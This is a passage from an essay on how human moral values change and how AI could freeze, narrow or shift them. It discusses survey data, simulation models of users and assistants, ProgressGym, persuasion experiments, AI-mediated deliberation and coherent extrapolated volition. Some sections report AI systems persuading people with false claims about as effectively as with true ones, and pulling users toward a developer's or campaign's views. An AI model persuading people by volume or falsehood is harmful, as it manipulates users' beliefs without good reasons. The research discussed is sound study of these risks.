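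The categories also don't show why somebody changed. A woman who starts by weighing all eight factors and ends by looking only at years of life gained may have worked out what she cares about, or she may be tired of the survey. Her choices would be the same in both cases, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell legitimate changes from arbitrary ones by looking at choices alone. They recommend asking people for their reasons. That would help, although people can invent a reason for a choice they made because they wanted to finish.

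The difference matters to anyone who trains an AI system on people's moral choices. The researchers fitted two of their three kinds of model to individuals, and those two had error rates about sixteen percentage points higher for people in the least stable group than for people in the most stable one. Errors for the least stable group also tended to grow as time passed after training. If a developer kept updating the model on the woman's choices, it would follow the changes in them whether she had found new values or was only tired.

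### What AI could speed up

AI can't make cohort replacement faster. In the decade of rapid progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, about a sixth of adults would be replaced. If there were a 60-point gap in opinion between the new adults and those who died, average opinion would move by ten points. If medicine doubled the length of adult life, the change would eventually shrink to five points per decade.

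Wealth could come much sooner, but its effect on values would mostly come later. If Inglehart and Welzel are right that people form their priorities while growing up, a child born at the start of a rich decade would be only ten at its end. Only people aged eight to eighteen at its start would have grown up partly in the new conditions and reached voting age by its end, and they are the same sixth of the population. Insecurity may change values faster, as the dips during inflation suggest.

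AI could make the most difference through arguments. Without prompting, perhaps one or two people in a hundred lastingly change their view on a typical question in two years. After a single class, opinion among students differed by fourteen points. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because nobody knows how many of the students would have given the same answer two years later. But the contrast suggests that adults' views are stable partly because people seldom have to defend them, which a Socratic assistant could change. If adults responded as the students did, one such discussion would shift opinion more than ten years of cohort replacement.

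The real effect would probably be smaller. The students were young, had signed up for a philosophy course, and weren't also taught a class defending meat-eating. Outside a university, AI systems could argue for both sides, and could also persuade people by means unrelated to good reasons. Such discussions also take up people's time, which AI can't multiply. Every adult could plausibly spend an hour discussing factory farming, but an hour on each of fifty new questions would take more than a working week, not counting the time needed to change their behavior.

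AI could speed up changes in what people do without any of this, by making the better option cheaper, as with meat grown from cells. It could also let everyone know at once that a leader has changed sides or that a view has become respectable. That may be the quickest way to change a whole society's opinion, but it would work equally well for a bad view. To find out whether people really held the new view, researchers would still have to wait and ask them again.

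## Whether AI holds human values in place or helps them change

Developers use what people have already written and chosen to teach an AI system about human values. People then ask the system about their jobs, their parents and the news, and some adopt its views. What they write afterwards helps train the next system. People have always influenced each other's values in similar loops, as when parents teach children who later change their parents' minds. But one AI system can talk to millions of people in a day, and its developers may not know how much of what it learns from people came from an earlier version of itself.

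The loop freezes values if people rely heavily on a system whose picture of them is out of date. Suppose an assistant has planned Marta's meals for five years. When she begins to have doubts about eating pork, it keeps suggesting sausages and reminds her how much her father likes them. The loop narrows values if one system collects everyone's views and gives everyone the same blend in return. It moves values if the system pulls people towards something outside their own past, such as its developer's principles or a position that a campaign has paid to promote through it. One system could do all three by drawing people to a single view and then keeping them there.

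### People and their assistants

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of the loop. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, and described each pair with three lists of 60 numbers:

- V is what the person values.
- M is the assistant's estimate of what the person values.
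- E is the set of values that would serve the person best under present conditions.

At each step, the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards the person's current values:

new M = M + λ × (V − M)

The person's values change for several reasons at once:

new V = V + α × (M − V) + w × (E − V) + s × (neighbours' average − V) + a small random change

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns, α is how strongly it influences the person, w is how fast the person learns from experience, and s is how strongly other people influence them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they expect people to trust an assistant that matches them closely. In the equations, α only pulls people towards their own past.

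Everyone in the basic model has an assistant, and people use it more the better it matches them, with probability exp(−5d²), where d is the distance between V and M. People don't check whether the assistant's estimate suits the world, so they can fall into what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap, in which a person and an assistant keep agreeing while both fall behind. However, use affects only how well people do at the tasks they delegate. The pull α stays the same however little they use the assistant, so the model probably overstates the assistant's influence on people who have mostly stopped using it.

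### Falling behind

Suppose conditions change steadily in one direction, at a speed of v per step. The person's values end up changing at the same speed, but they trail behind by:

lag = (v ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ)

Social influence drops out of this formula. When everyone faces the same conditions, it only passes values around among people.

In the paper's default settings, v is 0.002, w is 0.05, and α and λ are both 0.1. Without AI influence, people would lag by 0.002 ÷ 0.05 = 0.04, or 20 steps. With the assistant, their lag doubles to 0.08. The assistant's own estimate lags by 0.1, but it is only 0.02 from the person's, so the probability that the person uses the assistant stays at 99.8%.

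The table gives the lag for other settings. Its last column counts how many steps ago the person's values would have suited conditions.

| Setting | Lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
| No AI influence (α = 0) | 0.04 | 20 |
| Defaults (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1) | 0.08 | 40 |
| Strong influence, fast learning (α = 0.5, λ = 0.5) | 0.08 | 40 |
| Defaults, with half of the person's picture of the world coming from the assistant | 0.18 | 90 |
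| Strong influence, slow learning (α = 0.5, λ = 0.1) | 0.24 | 120 |
| Defaults, with nine-tenths of that picture coming from the assistant | 0.98 | 490 |

A highly influential assistant does no more harm than a weak one if it learns quickly enough, because the harm depends on the ratio of α to λ. The most dangerous assistant is one that also supplies people's information about the world. If everything they knew about current conditions came through it, the lag would grow without limit.

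However, values keep moving in every row of the table. Tomašev and colleagues call the effect value lock-in, but most of it is delay. They prove that people recover from any sudden change as long as all the settings are above zero. In one simulation, people under strong AI influence (α = 0.5) appear stuck after a very large shock, but the simulation ends 120 steps later. With the other settings at their defaults, the equations imply that the gap halves about every 90 steps, so it would still have been closing. Real lock-in would require the assistant to stop updating altogether or block all other influences.

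A lag between people's values and their conditions does little harm when conditions change slowly. The paper scores how well the two fit as exp(−2 × lag²), which gives 99.7% without AI influence and 98.7% with the default assistant. If conditions changed ten times as fast, the lags would be ten times as long, and the scores would fall to 73% without AI influence and 28% with the assistant. An assistant that is harmless in an ordinary decade could therefore be a serious handicap in a decade with a century's worth of change. But a step in the model doesn't represent a fixed amount of time, and the settings don't come from measurements of real people, so the model can't predict how large the effect would be.

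People also help create the conditions they live in, since laws tend to follow opinion. Tomašev and colleagues find that an assistant can therefore slow institutions as well as people, which they call double stagnation. For example, if institutions follow opinion as quickly as people learn from experience, society without AI influence would change at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. The default assistant would reduce that fraction to a third.

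As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which the assistant influences a person less and learns faster when that person's values are far from E, the values that suit the times. But the assistant would need to know E to do this, and working out which values suit the times is the hardest part of the question. They say that designers would have to rely on indirect signals.

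E stands for whatever values work best under present conditions, so it is also not a moral standard. In Berlin in 1933, people did better if they dropped any sympathy for their gay neighbours. An assistant that kept reminding them of what they had thought in 1929 would have held their values in place, which might have done some good. The paper acknowledges that its model can't distinguish adaptation from harmful drift. The model also leaves out cohort replacement, because its simulated people never die. Children might be freer than their parents, since an assistant would have no record of what they used to think.

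### Hearing your own opinion back

A personal assistant keeps each person close to her past values, so people who differed can go on differing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) explains how a single system that learns from everybody could make people agree and then make them far too confident.

Imagine that 100 people are trying to estimate some unknown number. In each round, they all take a rough measurement and tell an AI system what they now believe and how sure they are. The system combines their answers with its own measurements and announces the result. Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains what they said in the last round. The system makes the same mistake about them. Let *a* be how much weight the system gives each person's belief, and *b* how much weight each person gives the system's, where 1 means taking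 it at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to settle on a false answer if:

100 × a × b > 1

To see why, suppose both weights are 0.1. The system gives an answer with one unit of confidence, and each person adds a tenth of a unit to their own. The system then adds a tenth of what each of the 100 people reports, so it gets back 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 unit, which is its own original confidence but looks like new evidence. With slightly higher weights, confidence compounds each round, while real measurements add to it only at a steady rate, so chance errors from the early rounds outweigh everything people learn later. In simulations, beliefs approached the truth just below the threshold, at 0.9, but every run at 1.1 ended at a wrong answer.

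People could avoid this by remembering that the system got its view from them, so its agreement isn't independent evidence. They may also trust an adviser less when it represents more people, so Qiu and colleagues don't claim that millions of users would automatically cross the threshold. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion also work against the effect, but how strongly is an open question. The proof also assumes that there is a truth to miss. Anti-realists may not accept this about values, but they can still object to people growing more certain without being given a new reason.

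To see how this might work with opinions instead of numbers, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model play 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and announced a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. Opinions on every topic converged near one end of the range of views rather than in the middle, so the loop had shifted opinion as well as narrowed it. But the researchers told the simulated people to consult the authority and how much to trust it, and gave them no new evidence. The result may reflect how one language model behaves under those instructions more than how people behave.

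For evidence from real people, they used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They arranged 5.4 million concepts from the conversations in a tree, with general ideas near the trunk and specific ones at the tips. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts picked from it at random were usually far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

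The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards each of the three times the site replaced a model with a newer version. One would expect this if each version had learnt from people whom earlier versions had influenced. The result for one replacement depended on how the researchers measured diversity. Among the most active 1% of users, all six variants of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after replacements, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

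Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A lasting change in what people used the chatbot for could have caused them, and what someone types into a chatbot isn't a record of what they believe. The data also can't show that a new version had absorbed opinions spread by earlier ones, which the feedback loop requires. The models are now long out of date. An AI company could run a much better test by giving randomly chosen users different versions and tracking their views for several years.

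### Learning from nine centuries of text

If training AI on present opinion risks preserving its mistakes, developers might instead train it on how opinion changes. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, called this aim progress alignment and built tools for studying it. They collected texts written between 1221 and 2022 and used them to train 18 language models, two for each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of the time. To compare the models' values, they asked each one thousands of questions about moral dilemmas and views of the world, and reduced its answers to 19 scores.

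An AI system then goes through the centuries in order on one of three tasks. In the "follow" task, it has to keep up with the values of each century's model. In the "predict" task, it has to approximate the values of later centuries before seeing them. The "coevolve" task adds the feedback loop by using the system's answers to help train the stand-in for the next century's people. The score depends on how closely the stand-in's values still come to resemble those of later centuries, so a system that holds them back scores badly.

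Qiu and colleagues compared systems that adjusted to each new century with systems that tried to extend the trend. They describe the results as exploratory, and neither approach was best at everything. Their checks suggested that the historical models reflected past trends in values only to a limited extent. The researchers made each one by further training Llama 3, a modern model, so the thirteenth-century model had already learnt from twenty-first-century text. Nearly all the historical text is in English, so it mostly reflects one culture.

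A deeper problem with the scoring is that it counts closeness to later values as progress. This builds in the circularity problem, because a system that matches later values scores just as well if those values merely drifted. A system trained this way in Berlin in 1929 would have scored well by predicting what people would say in 1939. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about where progress leads, but it is neutral only in that it accepts whatever direction history took.

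The predict task could still help show whether values have a direction. If values change at random, nobody should be able to predict nineteenth-century changes from eighteenth-century texts. If a system could do so on many questions, without having seen any later text, that would be good evidence against random change, but it would not show that the direction was good.

Later work has concentrated on the loop that the coevolve task imitates. Tianyi Qiu, who led the project, went on to lead the study of WildChat, which looked for signs of this loop in real conversations. Tomašev and colleagues, whose adaptive alignment belongs to the same line of work, describe a 2026 proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat alignment as regulating how AI influences the development of people's preferences. All of these proposals need some way to tell good changes in values from bad ones, which a longer historical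 record doesn't provide.

### Values that developers choose

AI systems also have values that their developers chose for them. Tomašev and colleagues model these values as a fixed point that pulls on every assistant, whatever its user thinks. Suppose two communities have no contact with each other, and the values that suit them lie at +1 and −1. If the developer's values lie at 0 and pull on the assistants as strongly as the users' values do, the communities will end up at +0.5 and −0.5 under the model's default settings, which halves the difference between them. Unlike the effect of a lag, this convergence doesn't fade with time, because the developer's values stay fixed.

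Some evidence suggests that current models have a narrower range of values than people. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Tomašev and colleagues, studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the responses of the language models tested. We would expect to see this difference before models made people's values more alike, but it doesn't show that they have done so.

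Whether the pull is permanent depends on whether developers treat a model's values as fixed. A model trained on people's ratings of its answers keeps reflecting the preferences people had when they gave those ratings, until somebody retrains it. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and quoted by Tomašev and colleagues, contrasts rules, which are predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation", with judgement, which "can adapt to novel situations". They think a model that relies on judgement should in principle cope better as circumstances change.

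But a model can adapt to new situations without revising its values. Suppose a developer gives a model a fixed commitment to honesty, and someone asks it whether a copied digital mind may sign contracts in the original's name. The model would need judgement to work out what honesty requires, but its commitment to honesty wouldn't change. So preferring judgement to rules doesn't settle whether a model should be able to conclude that one of its values was a mistake.

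If a model's values never change, it will pass on its developer's blind spots for as long as people use it. If it can revise them in response to good arguments, it may also revise them in response to bad arguments that sound good, and its users may not notice. If only the developer can revise them, a few employees will influence the values of millions of people. Developers can share this power by consulting the public, as in the experiment Collective Constitutional AI (2024), which drew a model's principles from public deliberation. For moral change, it is probably best that people revise a model's values openly and at intervals, because a written amendment gives them a specific change to debate, which gradual drift does not.

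### Fourteen minutes with a persuader

The loop matters only if people take views from AI, and there is now strong evidence that they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

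AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points more than the control conversation did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people recruited online and 6.9 for professional canvassers. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points on topics they had chosen and researched in advance. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups.

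The AI systems' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

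These conversations gave people many arguments and facts, but people seem to have reflected on them very little. False claims persuaded people about as much as true ones, and people felt they had learnt as much from the false ones. The conversations may not have changed anyone's values, since a person who hears 37 claims about the effects of a tax can change her mind about the tax and still care about the same things.

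Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment on charity donations from a £1 bonus, people gave 21 pence more than the control group after talking to AI and 7 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers. Neither difference was detectable when people made a new decision about four and a half months later.

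This fits the evidence that adults rarely change their minds for good. A single conversation seems to move people away from a settled view, but they mostly return to it. An assistant that someone talks to every day could push again before the last effect had worn off, though the experiment doesn't show whether such effects would add up or whether people would stop listening. It also shows that AI can move people towards whatever position it is instructed to argue for, so nothing about the technology itself makes it preserve existing values. Even if every campaign had an equally good AI persuader, developers could still influence the outcome by deciding which positions their systems would argue for.

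Researchers could test more directly whether participants had reflected by telling them which claims were false and asking for their opinions again. Participants who had weighed reasons should change their minds again if they had relied on those claims, while those who had been impressed by the sheer number of claims might not change their minds at all.

### Words that a group can accept

AI can also influence people by helping them find agreement, and faster ways of doing this are needed. In the early 2000s, Americans began to question how their hospitals allocated donated kidneys. Doctors and patients widely praised the new system that resulted, but reaching it took twenty years and many rounds of public consultation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* to introduce the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that several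 of them built and tested in a 2024 study. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding.

The procedure takes about fifteen minutes per question. Up to five people write down their views on an issue, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several statements that might express their common ground. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses those rankings to hold a simulated election. The group votes on the leading drafts and criticises the winner. The system then writes revised statements in the same way, and the group votes again.

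A modest majority of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share at just over 56%, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) gives the number of participants as 5,734. Groups were less divided afterwards. The system's first draft weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, and its revision after the criticisms gave the minority somewhat more weight than that. The team then repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of people in Britain and found the same pattern, with groups shifting in the same direction on some topics. An independent replication would be stronger evidence, especially with larger groups, because a statement that a thousand people can all accept might be too bland to guide a decision.

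This comes closer to reflection than the persuasion experiments do. Participants had to explain their reasons, read a statement that took other people's reasons into account, and criticize it. Nobody was trying to persuade them of a position chosen in advance. But the designers deliberately did not consider the quality of the opinions. The system searches for wording that people will endorse, and would do the same for a group whose members all shared the same prejudice. Participants also never talked to each other directly, so they couldn't ask each other the kind of question that Marta's friend asked about dogs.

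*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. In practice, people may move towards a group statement because they can see where the group stands, as Marta did in the canteen. The fall in disagreement doesn't show whether this happened. A further experiment could show some groups only the statement's conclusion and others its reasons as well. If both moved equally far, the reasons probably had little effect.

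All such methods still require people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so they are limited by people's attention. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to remove this limit by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That could let a whole country be consulted on fifty new questions in a week, which no human process could do. But a representative can work only from what it knows about the person it represents. If Marta's representative had joined a debate about pigs the week before her friend asked about dogs, it would have defended a principle she was about to give up.

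## Whether reflection leads different people to the same values

An AI representative could speak for Marta's future self if it could predict where her thinking would lead. It could speak for everyone if all people would reach the same values given enough time and good arguments. It would then matter little who did the reflecting. But if people don't converge, a long reflection might leave them further apart than before.

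### What people would have to agree on

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would converge under reasonably good conditions, where nothing would stop them from creating an excellent future once they wanted to. They mean widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, in which most people with power reach the same moral view, the view is right, and they care enough to act on it. These people would need to want what is good *de dicto*, whatever it turned out to be. Many people who read drafts of the essay thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of reaching the right view and being motivated to act on it.

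The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so rough agreement isn't enough. Suppose two groups each list the improvements they want, in order. Both lists start with curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, and they may match for many items after that. If they differ at the end, one group's ideal future could still be nearly worthless to the other.

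People with very different outlooks agree on a lot today. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and some disputes about euthanasia are about what would happen if it were legal rather than about values. People with different values can all want health, because it is useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good for people, can vote for the same hospital as someone who thinks people are better off when they get what they want. But with much more powerful technology, the hedonist might prefer beings in constant bliss who want almost nothing, which would appall the other voter.

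Some agreement also comes from pressure. Mormons practised polygamy as part of their religion until the US government pushed them to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

People have also done very little reflecting so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot and are bound to be close together after ten metres, but could be anywhere after 100 miles. If the walkers wandered at random, the expected distance between them would grow with the square root of time, so walking a hundred times as long would leave them ten times as far apart. Nobody knows whether reflection works like this or is more like walking towards the same mountain, in which case people would end up together wherever they started.

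### If there is a moral truth

If moral realism is true, there is a moral truth that different people could discover through reflection, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this makes convergence more likely. But they worry that people might not act on that truth, which they expect would strike most people as weird or even alien.

Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If externalists are right that it doesn't, a whole society could discover the moral truth and carry on as before, much as people who believe they should give more to charity often don't. On the internalist view, anyone who believed the truth would have some motive to act on it, but this would give people a reason to avoid learning it. For example, a man might decide not to consult an AI adviser because he suspects it would leave him unable to justify spending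 more on his wife's birthday than on a stranger's.

People can also limit what an adviser may question. Politicians tend to hire advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. A religious believer could likewise ask a superintelligence how best to serve his faith without asking whether that faith is true.

Wealth might make people more willing to do what is right. Most people would satisfy their selfish wants sooner than their wish to do good, so someone a million times richer might spend nearly everything on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this argument some weight, but how much today's billionaires donate offers little support for it. Their wealth of about $16 trillion would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wants also have no limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies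 than a rival.

Much of this argument depends on the claim that the truth would seem alien, which is a guess. If Huemer is right that people have been discovering moral truths gradually, each step should seem only a little odd to those who take it. People might gradually come to accept a view that they would have rejected if they had heard it all at once. Children might also find it natural to live by a principle that their parents believed but couldn't follow. But both processes take generations.

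### If there isn't

Anti-realists can still think that people make moral mistakes. On one such view, subjectivism, what is good depends on a person's own attitudes or, in more sophisticated versions, on the attitudes she would have after ideal reflection. This makes it easier to explain why she would be motivated to do what is good, because the standard is her own. But nothing in subjectivism makes different people's standards converge.

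MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "free parameters" for the choices that reflection leaves open. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. Quenching a thirst feels little like solving a puzzle or knowing that one's child is happy, and a complete description of the brain wouldn't rank these pleasures. A small difference in ranking could lead the two people to use a galaxy in completely different ways.

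The essay makes it look less likely that humans would converge on the same values, as many people hope they would even if aliens and AI systems didn't share those values. A shared human nature seems too vague to settle so many details. Unless something about the world draws all kinds of minds towards the same view, even humans will probably end up with different values. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures would be excellent. If many different futures would be excellent, a common liking for company, freedom and play might be enough to reach one.

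Some readers replied that after reflecting, they would want other people to get what those people wanted too. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this prediction to a six-year-old's confidence that she and her classmate will be best friends forever.

### Which version of Marta

In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, Joe Carlsmith finds a similar problem within a single person. If Marta should value whatever an ideal version of her would value, somebody has to decide what makes that version ideal. Even the seemingly uncontroversial requirement that she have all the relevant information might take a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with such a brain, whose favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and probably isn't conscious. He can't tell whether this self has seen something precious or is no longer someone he should listen to.

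Some ways of changing a person's values, such as a blow to the head, clearly don't count as reflection. It is harder to decide whether reading a novel counts if the novel contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists. A reader will say afterwards that it opened her eyes, but a brainwashed person may say the same. Her present views about how to reflect may not settle the question either, because they might be mistaken or conflict with each other. Asking which method her ideal self would choose doesn't help until she knows which self is ideal.

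The order in which she hears arguments could matter as well. Imagine twins, Ines and Rosa, who start with identical values. Each has inherited £100,000 and plans to give half to strangers in need and half to her family. There are two arguments that neither has heard:

- The distance argument holds that a child's need is just as serious when the child is far away, so favouring one's family is mostly bias.
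- The loyalty argument holds that a woman who helps her brother only when no stranger needs the money more isn't much of a sister, so favouring one's family is part of loving them.

Suppose the distance argument adds £30,000 to the strangers' share, but persuades only someone who plans to give strangers at least £40,000. The loyalty argument takes £30,000 away, but persuades only someone who plans to give them £60,000 or less. Ines hears the distance argument first, and Rosa hears the loyalty argument first.

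| Strangers' share | At the start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | £50,000 | £80,000 | £80,000 |
| Rosa | £50,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |

Ines hears the distance argument first, so the loyalty argument sounds to her like an excuse for the bias she has just given up. Rosa hears the loyalty argument first and learns to see it as cold to count her nephew as one child among millions, which is how she then understands the distance argument. They know the same facts, and neither contradicts herself. Both may be in reflective equilibrium, and hearing the arguments again won't change their minds.

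Without the thresholds, each twin would add £30,000 and subtract £30,000, and both would end where they began. Order has a lasting effect here because the first argument changes which later arguments a twin finds convincing. Something similar seems to happen to real people. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman showed professional philosophers a series of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, and also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards.

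AI could help measure how much the order of arguments affects the view a person reaches. Ten arguments have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and a system could simulate Ines hearing them in a large sample of those orders. If 95% of the sampled orders led her to a view she didn't hold, she would have good reason to doubt her own. If the results were evenly split between two views, she would have to choose between them.

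Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about his own possible selves. They would probably agree on some things, since hardly any of them would devote their resources to eating bricks. Where they disagree, he treats them as advisers without final authority. He partly creates his values by deciding which of them to trust, much like what Torges calls "becoming".

### Asking what humanity would want

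The best-known proposal that relies on convergence is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes the next step as finding the desires that converge.

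In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to moral views and uses three measures of how far one can trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are, muddle is how much they contradict one another, and distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today.

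In his original rules, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. Where humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the system would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

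Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules before finishing the essay because he feared they would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. The system's main task would be to find out what humanity wanted to replace that design with. This requires less convergence, since people can agree on a next step without agreeing on all of ethics. He also thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand theory of morality to discover. Different first designs might lead to different final ones, and he could accept this as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. However, each final design might count as nice by its own standards.

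Value drift is also a problem for the proposal. Yudkowsky wanted the system to anticipate moral growth, because he believed humanity's moral ideas had improved greatly over the last few thousand years. If some of that change was drift rather than improvement, an accurate prediction of how people's values would change will include more drift.

Random drift might do little damage, since a fashion that could go either way would show up as spread in people's extrapolated wishes, and the system would hold back. Predictable drift is more dangerous because it looks like convergence. If easy comfort would make nearly everyone care less about freedom, their extrapolated wishes would agree, even though nobody had found a reason to care less.

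Yudkowsky answers that the system should count only the influences people would want it to count. He suggests, for example, that it might ignore the pull of trashy television. But before Marta took the job in the city, she might have wanted the system to ignore how five years in the canteen would change her, whereas afterwards she would probably want it to count that influence. Somebody has to decide whether the system should follow her earlier or later wishes.

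### Countries moving apart

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that the values of different countries had become less alike, although one might expect trade, travel and education to have made them more alike. They analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries that took part in the World Values Survey more than once between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they calculated every country's average answer and measured how widely the averages varied. The averages grew further apart on 27 of the questions, especially those about tolerance and personal freedom.

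| Question | Increase in variation between countries |
|---|---|
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 141% |
| Whether prostitution is justifiable | 94% |
| Whether euthanasia is justifiable | 61% |
| Whether obedience is an important quality in children | 42% |

Two countries' values can change in the same direction while growing further apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Such divergence is compatible with the rising trend in values favouring personal freedom that *Emancipating Sexuality* reports from earlier rounds of the same survey. A moral realist could argue that both places are moving toward the same values and that Canada is closer to them.

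That explanation doesn't work for every country. In Australia's first survey, 39% of people named obedience as an important quality in children, compared with 32% in Pakistan's first survey. By the most recent surveys, the figure had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan. Wealth doesn't seem to have the same effect everywhere either. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. Under Inglehart and Welzel's theory, this should have moved both towards similar values.

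Among 33 countries surveyed in each of three decades, values diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s, but the differences between countries showed no clear change after that. Neighbouring countries have grown more alike. Jackson and Medvedev caution that a different set of questions might give a different result.

A larger limitation is that the survey doesn't show whether anyone had reflected on their values. The results are good evidence that modern life doesn't bring the world's values together by itself, but little evidence of what would happen if people thought harder.

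### Four days of discussion

Deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, comes closer to testing this. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and then bring its members together for a few days. Participants read balanced briefing papers, talk in small moderated groups, question experts and politicians, and take the survey again.

In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues did this with 523 registered voters from across the United States, in an event called America in One Room. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. Democrats became less supportive of some of their own party's expensive proposals, such as giving every newborn a government bond. The parties drew closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply.

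These are very large changes for four days, but discussion doesn't always bring people together. Robert Luskin and colleagues looked at 21 deliberative polls and found only a faint tendency for members of a small group to become more alike. Christian List and colleagues found that discussion often helped people agree on what they disagreed about. Participants became more likely to arrange the options along the same scale, such as from cheapest to most generous, even if they preferred different points on it.

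One plausible explanation for the American result is that many people had taken their views from their party and never examined them. A weekend away from party cues could then remove a lot of disagreement that didn't rest on values.

Participants in each poll also usually come from one country or region, so they start with much in common. Researchers could run separate polls in Australia and Pakistan on how to bring up children, using the same briefing papers, and see whether the two averages moved closer. If this happened on many questions and in many pairs of countries, it would be much better evidence of convergence than anything available now. The organisers would first have to write papers that people in both countries considered balanced.

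### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree might still get most of what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to an excellent future is for a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, to reach the right moral view and bargain with everyone else. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such bargains moral trade. For example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob starts recycling in return for Annie's promise to stop littering, both will think the world has improved.

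The gains from trade could be enormous if groups want different things. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar sort of utopia, for which the Milky Way has plenty of room, while a few utilitarians want to create as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy people can reach, both get nearly everything they want. Most people may also care little about digital minds, but if treating those minds well is only a small sacrifice, a minority that does care could pay the majority to do it.

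Groups can also pool their resources. Suppose one group cares only about bliss, another only about wisdom, and each controls half of the resources. If they act separately, each gets half of what it could have achieved with all the resources. If together they can create beings who are 90% as blissful and 90% as wise as possible, each gets 90%. AI could make such agreements easier to find and enforce.

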